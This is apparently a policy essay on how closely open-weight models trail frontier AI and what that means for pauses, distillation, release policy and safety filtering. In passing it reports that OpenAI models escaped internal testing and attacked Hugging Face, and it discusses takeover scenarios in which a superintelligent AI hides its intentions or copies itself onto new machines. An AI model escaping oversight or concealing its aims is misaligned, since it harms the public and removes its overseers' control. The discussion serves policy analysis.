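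The fourth premise holds for some dangers and fails for others. GLM-5.3 was months behind the frontier, but Epoch reported in October that it could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Those users were exposed regardless of how good the best closed model was. Military rivalry is different because relative strength matters. Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that the capability gap must be large and durable enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures, which a few months' lead on a benchmark may not provide.

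### The effect of a pause

A simple model shows what happens to a lead when the leader slows down. Suppose the leader normally advances one step a month and a follower is six months, or six steps, behind. A pure copier learns only from the leader's released models and reproduces each one six months after its release. An independent follower does its own research and advances one step a month whatever the leader does. Then the leader stops advancing.

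| Length of the pause | Pure copier | Independent follower |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months behind | 3 months behind |
| 6 months | Level | Level |
| 9 months | Level | 3 months ahead |

The copier catches up with the leader and stops, since it has nothing left to copy. If the leader resumes after a shorter pause of three months, the copier will later have to wait three months for new models to copy, and its lag will return to six months. Every later ability then becomes public three months later than it otherwise would have, which gives everyone more time. The independent follower stays three months behind permanently, so the pause halves the leader's head start and doesn't delay the follower's releases. Real followers, which distil and also do their own research, fall between these two cases.

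Withholding models also affects copiers more than independent followers. If the leader keeps each model private for four months before releasing it, a copier that needs six months after release trails the leader's internal frontier by ten months, though a comparison of released models would still show a lag of six. An independent follower six months behind the internal frontier doesn't rely on the releases, so withholding wouldn't slow it, and it would appear to be only two months behind. The leader can use the extra four months for its own safety research, but outside defenders benefit only if they get early access, as the partners in Project Glasswing did.

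The model assumes a constant lag, a constant pace and a single leader. With several companies near the front, a pause by one may mostly help the next. Anthropic has said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

The assumption of a constant pace may be the least realistic. If AI-assisted research tripled the pace, a six-month lag would cover 18 of the original steps instead of 6. Epoch's averages do not show this happening up to May 2026. The lag rose from three months to four while the gap in scores rose from about seven points to eight. But Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors.

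A larger capability gap gives the leader stronger tools relative to followers, but it does not give defenders more time. They would still have six months before each capability level became public, and they would have to prepare for three times as much new capability in that period.

### Whether an older model still matters

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors relied on such a gap in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI far more capable than humans arrives within about three years. Open models play no part in it. A LessWrong post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”*, objected that open models are harder to make safe and are available to a much larger number of dangerous people. The post also argued that a slowdown by the leading labs could increase the danger from misuse by delaying the advanced systems that are supposed to protect the world.

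Kokotajlo replied that open models would not be good enough by 2027 to create a super-virus on their own, and that few groups wanted one. He said he would be much more concerned if someone could show him, for example, ten groups that had the motive and lacked only the expertise. The post put the lag at about a year, and he wrote that during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, a year "is so long that it means irrelevance". If a minor lab published the equivalent of a February 2027 model in 2028, many superintelligent systems would already be at work. They would probably discover terrorists who used the model to build a weapon, and could limit the damage if an attack succeeded. He said he was not confident of this.

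The post's author asked why an AI that its developers feared losing control of in 2027 would not deserve a mention once the public had an equally capable one in 2028. Kokotajlo answered that space was limited, that the leaders would attack any rival that posed a real threat, and that whether public models were irrelevant depended on how fast AI took off. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, a follow-up from February 2026, objected that this protection would require near-global surveillance by about 2028, which no country could realistically impose alone. It added that AI was already beginning to help with biological weapons, while there was no sign of the army of superintelligences.

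Kokotajlo's reply works if the protective systems arrive before the dangerous open models and remain under human control. A lag of three to seven months leaves less time to get those systems in place than the year he was discussing, unless progress is proportionally faster. The reply also helps little if the leader pauses, because the protection comes from the leader's continued rapid progress.

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a different reason for setting open models aside. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), which the LessWrong post quotes, he predicted "far more divergence" between closed and open models over the next couple of years, because leading labs had stopped publishing their methods. This has not happened among released models. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind on its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November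 2026. Secrecy protected the leading labs less than he expected, and one commenter on the LessWrong post noted that other developers had copied reasoning, the main advance of that period, within a few months, sometimes for less than $5,000. He could still be right about models that labs keep to themselves, or if the American lead in data centres grows.

Scott Alexander, who helped to write AI 2027, thinks that even a short lag is useful. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he estimates the lag at about six months and argues that, if closed models were aligned and open ones dangerous, the closed models could use that time to warn people, prepare and plan a strategy. He expects defenders to keep the advantage afterwards. He adds that people who download a model can use it but generally cannot improve it as a frontier lab could, so a release does not create a new leader.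 But Alexander says that nobody currently knows how to align AI, and without aligned closed models the six months would provide much less protection.

Six months is also too short for some defences. A company with enough staff can patch its software in days, but Amodei worries that biology will strongly favour attackers. A capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take several years even in the best case. If the defence took two years and the lag was six months, people would be exposed for 18 months even if work began on the day the leader's model reached the dangerous level. Amodei presents this asymmetry as a possibility that developers should test before release.

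### Slowing down with followers close behind

In late July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories wanted the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their request does not mention open models, and it addresses followers only by making the effort international, so that the leaders would not have to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the difficulty in its title. Each lab may prefer that all of them slow down, yet lose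 ground if it does so by itself.

In his September essay, Amodei says that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it for alignment research. But Bauschard reports that he also thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which would otherwise pull ahead. In July, Amodei had written that distillation could bring China to within a few months of the US frontier. If it did, a slowdown by democracies alone could provide only a small part of that year or two.

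The limit is strict only for followers that would keep advancing independently. The more Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, the more a slower American frontier would slow them too. Amodei's plan calls for coordination with China and does not rely on this effect. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic also wants tighter export controls to lengthen the lead. In November, Amodei (2026) repeated both aims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

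Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, thinks the shortfall is much larger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is "nowhere near that long", so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would have the US pause as soon as possible to buy time and show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing.

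## Policy on open releases and distillation when the lag is short

If open models reach each dangerous ability within months of the frontier, people who worry about AI have to decide whether to oppose their release. In June 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt advised people mainly concerned about AI takeover not to campaign against open releases, at least for the models expected soon. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, and other developers seemed likely to reach that level soon. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that open models with this ability would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, but he thought their benefits would probably still outweigh that harm.

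### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 expected deaths a year is an average that comes mostly from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. The actual toll would be far below 100,000 in most years and far above it in a rare year. He thinks open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". A rise of exactly 0.1 percentage points gives 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take a rise of about 0.33 points, or pandemics that kill 100 million people on average. He does not set out the calculation, but he expects some attacks to be far worse than typical ones and worries that one well-publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings do.

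He calls the estimate quite uncertain, though he understands that experts in the field have similar ones. A commenter on the EA Forum compared it with historical deaths from epidemics, which killed an average of 0.0287% of humanity each year from 1900 to 2023. At the 2025 population, that rate would mean 2.36 million deaths a year, and another 100,000 would be an increase of about 4%.

Greenblatt's baseline is a world where nobody publishes such models and closed ones have good safeguards. The 100,000 deaths are therefore the toll of all such published models together, not of one more release.

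Greenblatt does not think the ordinary benefits of open models would justify this toll. If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% more than offering the same model as a closed service, and he doubts that it would.

His case therefore depends on takeover. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. A year's toll of 100,000 is 0.0012% of humanity, so a tiny reduction in those later deaths would offset it. The table shows the reduction needed under his estimate and two much lower ones.

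| Expected share of humanity killed later | Expected deaths | Reduction that offsets one year's toll |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Greenblatt) | 1.65 billion | 0.006% |
| 1% | 82 million | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | 1.2% |

Someone far less worried about takeover than Greenblatt could accept the trade, provided open models do reduce the risk. But if open models instead raised those later deaths by 0.006%, the total deaths from a year's availability would double on his figures.

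One reason he gives to expect a reduction is that safety researchers outside the companies can retrain an open model, study one that never refuses, and examine its internal workings. Another is that open models make the public more aware of what AI can do. But they also help outsiders advance AI in general, which he thinks is probably bad, though he speculates that they might slow progress by cutting the largest companies' revenue. The direction of the overall effect remains quite uncertain, and the benefit would be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

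A commenter on LessWrong questioned the research benefit of releasing large models, writing that safety researchers had barely used the full DeepSeek models and had worked instead with small ones, such as an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The commenter argued that small models would take longer to become useful to bioterrorists, and that their developers could filter out biology data without losing many customers. Releasing only small models could therefore keep most of the research benefit and avoid the most dangerous releases. People who replied agreed that the effect was uncertain but pointed out that researchers already used 70-billion-parameter models and would probably move to larger ones as the tools improved.

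Greenblatt does not campaign for release either. He describes it as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and says a company that published such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. But open models are popular, and he thinks opposing them would lose safety advocates political support they need for other things. He would rather press companies to keep their existing safety commitments, test their models properly and be honest about the results.

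### The abilities that would change his mind

Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful on balance once models can make algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves to new machines and keep running without human help. He thinks the same, a little less confidently, about models that can speed up research into new biological weapons. He also opposes releases that would reveal important training methods to rivals.

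Open models have moved towards the second of these abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 attempted the 32-step attack on the simulated company network ten times, completing it once and reaching step 17 on average. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Breaking into computers would help an AI survive on its own, but it would also need to find enough servers to run such a large model and to stay hidden. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test provides little evidence on either.

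Progress has been faster since the summer, which Amodei attributes mainly to AI's help with research, so closed models may be close to Greenblatt's research threshold. If they passed it in the summer, a lag of three to seven months would bring open models to it between autumn 2026 and early 2027. But there is evidence that closed models have not passed it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers frontier AI agents produced from open-ended AI research. This does not rule out a speedup by a factor of 1.5, because an AI that cannot write a good paper may still speed up research by writing code and running experiments.

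None of these results shows that an open model has passed one of the thresholds, and the Kimi K3 assessment did not cover biology. But Greenblatt's advice was for models at one level of ability, and it may soon no longer apply to the best open models. In 2025 he guessed that large companies and governments would probably not want to publish weights beyond that level, which would make campaigning unnecessary. He acknowledged that some might have commercial reasons to keep publishing them.

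### Waiting for the first harms

Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, but his argument is political and doesn't rely on any benefit to safety research. He thinks governments resist even small costs to prevent a disaster, then react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once the first harm occurs. He therefore argues that safety advocates should use their influence early only on dangers where the first harm would come too late to act on.

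Those dangers include takeover, because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, but not criminal hacking. Alexander expects open models to enable attacks that cost billions of dollars, unless defenders with their own AI prevent them. Society would survive such attacks, and he expects governments to ban the models afterwards.

Bioterrorism is the harder case. Alexander notes that the median death toll is zero among the bioterrorist attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists, and that familiar agents such as anthrax and ricin do not spread from person to person in a way that would kill millions. He argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times more effective. An anthrax mailing that would have killed one person might then kill two, and he expects that to be enough to cause a panic and a ban.

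Alexander grants that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the interval between those two levels. The chance of this depends heavily on how often attacks are attempted. If the interval lasts a year and AI-assisted attacks occur at random, an average of one attack every two years gives a 61% chance that the year passes without a warning, while an average of four a year gives a chance below 2%. Alexander thinks AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking will alarm governments anyway.

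The first incident to cause major alarm involved closed models. He cites an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face as an example of how people react to harm. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that OpenAI's models carried out the attack after escaping internal testing. A government responding to such an incident might regulate the leading laboratories and leave open models alone.

The argument also holds only if the ban takes effect before the much more dangerous weights become available. A ban cannot recall copies that people already have, and a ban in one country does not bind developers in another. Tests on closed models might reveal the more dangerous level first, but a government that waited for such a test would have only the length of the lag to act.

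### The industry letter

In July 2026 there were reports that some US officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open models. More than a hundred organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Many of the signatories build, host or sell hardware for open models.

Their economic argument is that open weights let a business choose a cheap model suited to its task, keep control of its data and avoid dependence on one supplier. The signatories accept that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find and repair weaknesses in a model they can inspect. Closed models can also fail or be breached, and relying on a few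 of them creates single points of failure. The signatories ask the government to avoid premature restrictions and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

In the terms of the 2024 framework, the signatories assume that defenders can absorb most of the added risk. Their argument also requires harms to appear gradually, so that a demonstrated harm is still manageable. Cybersecurity offers some support for the first assumption. For example, Hugging Face used an open model to investigate its breach. The signatories' comparison with open-source software is weaker. Users install volunteers' fixes to a program because the flaws endanger them, but someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

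The warning that restrictions could drive innovation overseas also depends on foreign developers publishing comparable models anyway. This is plausible when the lag is short, and a US-only restriction would then prevent less misuse than it appears to.

The signatories defend distillation, or training on another model's outputs, as a common and legitimate technique. They want targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction from closed models rather than broad restrictions on distillation.

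### Amodei's three requests

Anthropic did not sign. In a statement Anthropic published a few days later, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. That fear has little to do with open releases, because such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret. His second concern is misuse and misalignment, where he thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones. Banning American businesses from using open models would not help, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

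Amodei made three requests instead. The first is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling. This is mainly a way to lengthen the lag. It works only if a shortage of computing power is holding Chinese developers back, and Amodei argues that it is, because China can make only a limited number of chips itself.

Amodei's second request, action against industrial-scale distillation, follows from the first, because distillation reduces the computing needed to build a model and so partly defeats the chip controls. Amodei and the signatories of the industry letter both want targeted measures against distillation, and they disagree more about how serious the problem is. His request is worthwhile only if distillation shortens the lag considerably and companies can detect it among millions of ordinary customers. It would not affect a follower's own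 research.

The third is mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities. Amodei disputes the signatories' claims that openness necessarily helps with safeguards and favours defenders, and wants tests before release to settle such questions. One can support this policy without assuming that open models add much risk, but it requires tests that can detect the danger and an authority that will act on the results. The authority would also have to choose between a fixed baseline and one that rises with each release.

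Gaps in testing matter more when the lag is short, because an untested model with equivalent capabilities could appear within months. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, including in China. He thinks China might cooperate on reducing the risk from biological weapons, since they threaten it too.

### Filtering the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to remove a dangerous ability before publishing a model. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 23 October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on a huge amount of text.

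Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports Moonshot's finding that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as this training grew, although nobody was deliberately training it to attack systems. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, a model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores, including one for a rival open model from DeepSeek.

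| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and a model that fails one task in five will not much hinder an attacker who can try several flaws. Exploiting software probably draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

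The result looks better against a post-AI baseline. K3.1 Pro scored about five points below DeepSeek's model as released, and would have scored about five points above it without the removal. Moonshot justified the release in these relative terms, saying that it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This comparison, like OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3, leaves out the closed models' safeguards. The released model is plainly dangerous when measured against a pre-AI baseline, which was the standard in 2023.

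Kimi K3's low score may have been a side effect of distillation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples for a student model to learn from. If so, Anthropic's safeguards limited what K3 learned, but only until Moonshot raised the score with its own further training about three months later. Stopping distillation would slow followers in general but might not keep them from learning advanced hacking.

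Filtering may work better for biology, where an attacker needs specialised knowledge that a model cannot easily pick up from other subjects. An EA Forum explainer, *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, summarises the study *Deep Ignorance*, which removed biological-weapons material from models' training data. The filtered models did little better than chance on tests of dangerous biological knowledge and kept their general abilities. They still scored well below unfiltered models after further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing required. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool, and no defence in the study withstood both retraining and supplied information together. The models also had only 6.9 billion parameters, while Kimi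 K3 has about 400 times as many.

Greenblatt guessed that filtering virology data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. By his estimate, that would still leave 33,000 to 50,000 expected deaths a year.

### Resilience when capable models are widely available

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who helped write the 2024 framework, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. In November 2026 they announced STABL, a research organisation to study how society can adapt. They want a broad set of defences in which resilience, "the most neglected component today", becomes central and aligning AI models is only one part. They think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, even if capabilities keep improving quickly. They accept that slowing down can give society valuable time, but criticise those who treat it as the main way to stay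 safe.

The case for resilience depends less on measuring marginal risk than the other positions do. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is safer no matter which model the attacker used, who published it or whether it was distilled. A short lag strengthens the case, because dangerous abilities can then be kept from the public only briefly. But defences must be ready in time, and the slow organisational change that delays AI's effects can also delay defences, as with the open-source maintainers' backlog of unpatched flaws.

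Resilience is most practical where an attacker needs something besides a model. The EA Forum post *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* favours the lightest rules that would work, and describes open weights as the strongest objection to them. It suggests that governments could instead monitor the inputs to a weapon if those are easy to track.

For biological weapons, one such input is synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from commercial suppliers. Greenblatt recommends better software for screening those orders and serious checks on customers' identities. He thinks these measures could eliminate most of the risk from models that help amateurs, but not from later models that can substantially help with research into new weapons.
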